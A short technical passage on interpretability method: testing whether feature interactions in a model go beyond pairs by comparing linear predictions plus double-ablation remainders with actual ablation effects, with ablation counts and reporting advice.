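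Subtracting the linear prediction matters more for larger sets. In a linear chain of three features, the single and pairwise terms of the Möbius decomposition wrongly predict that ablating all three has no effect, while the linear prediction is correct. To test whether pairs are enough, a researcher can add the remainders from a larger set's double ablations to the linear prediction for that set and compare the total with the actual effect. If the two differ, three or more features must interact.

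With 16 active features in each of three layers, this takes 48 single and 1,128 double ablations per input, plus the larger ablations chosen for the test. The researcher should report errors in the units of the output as well as a correlation, and should choose replacement values that keep the larger ablations realistic.
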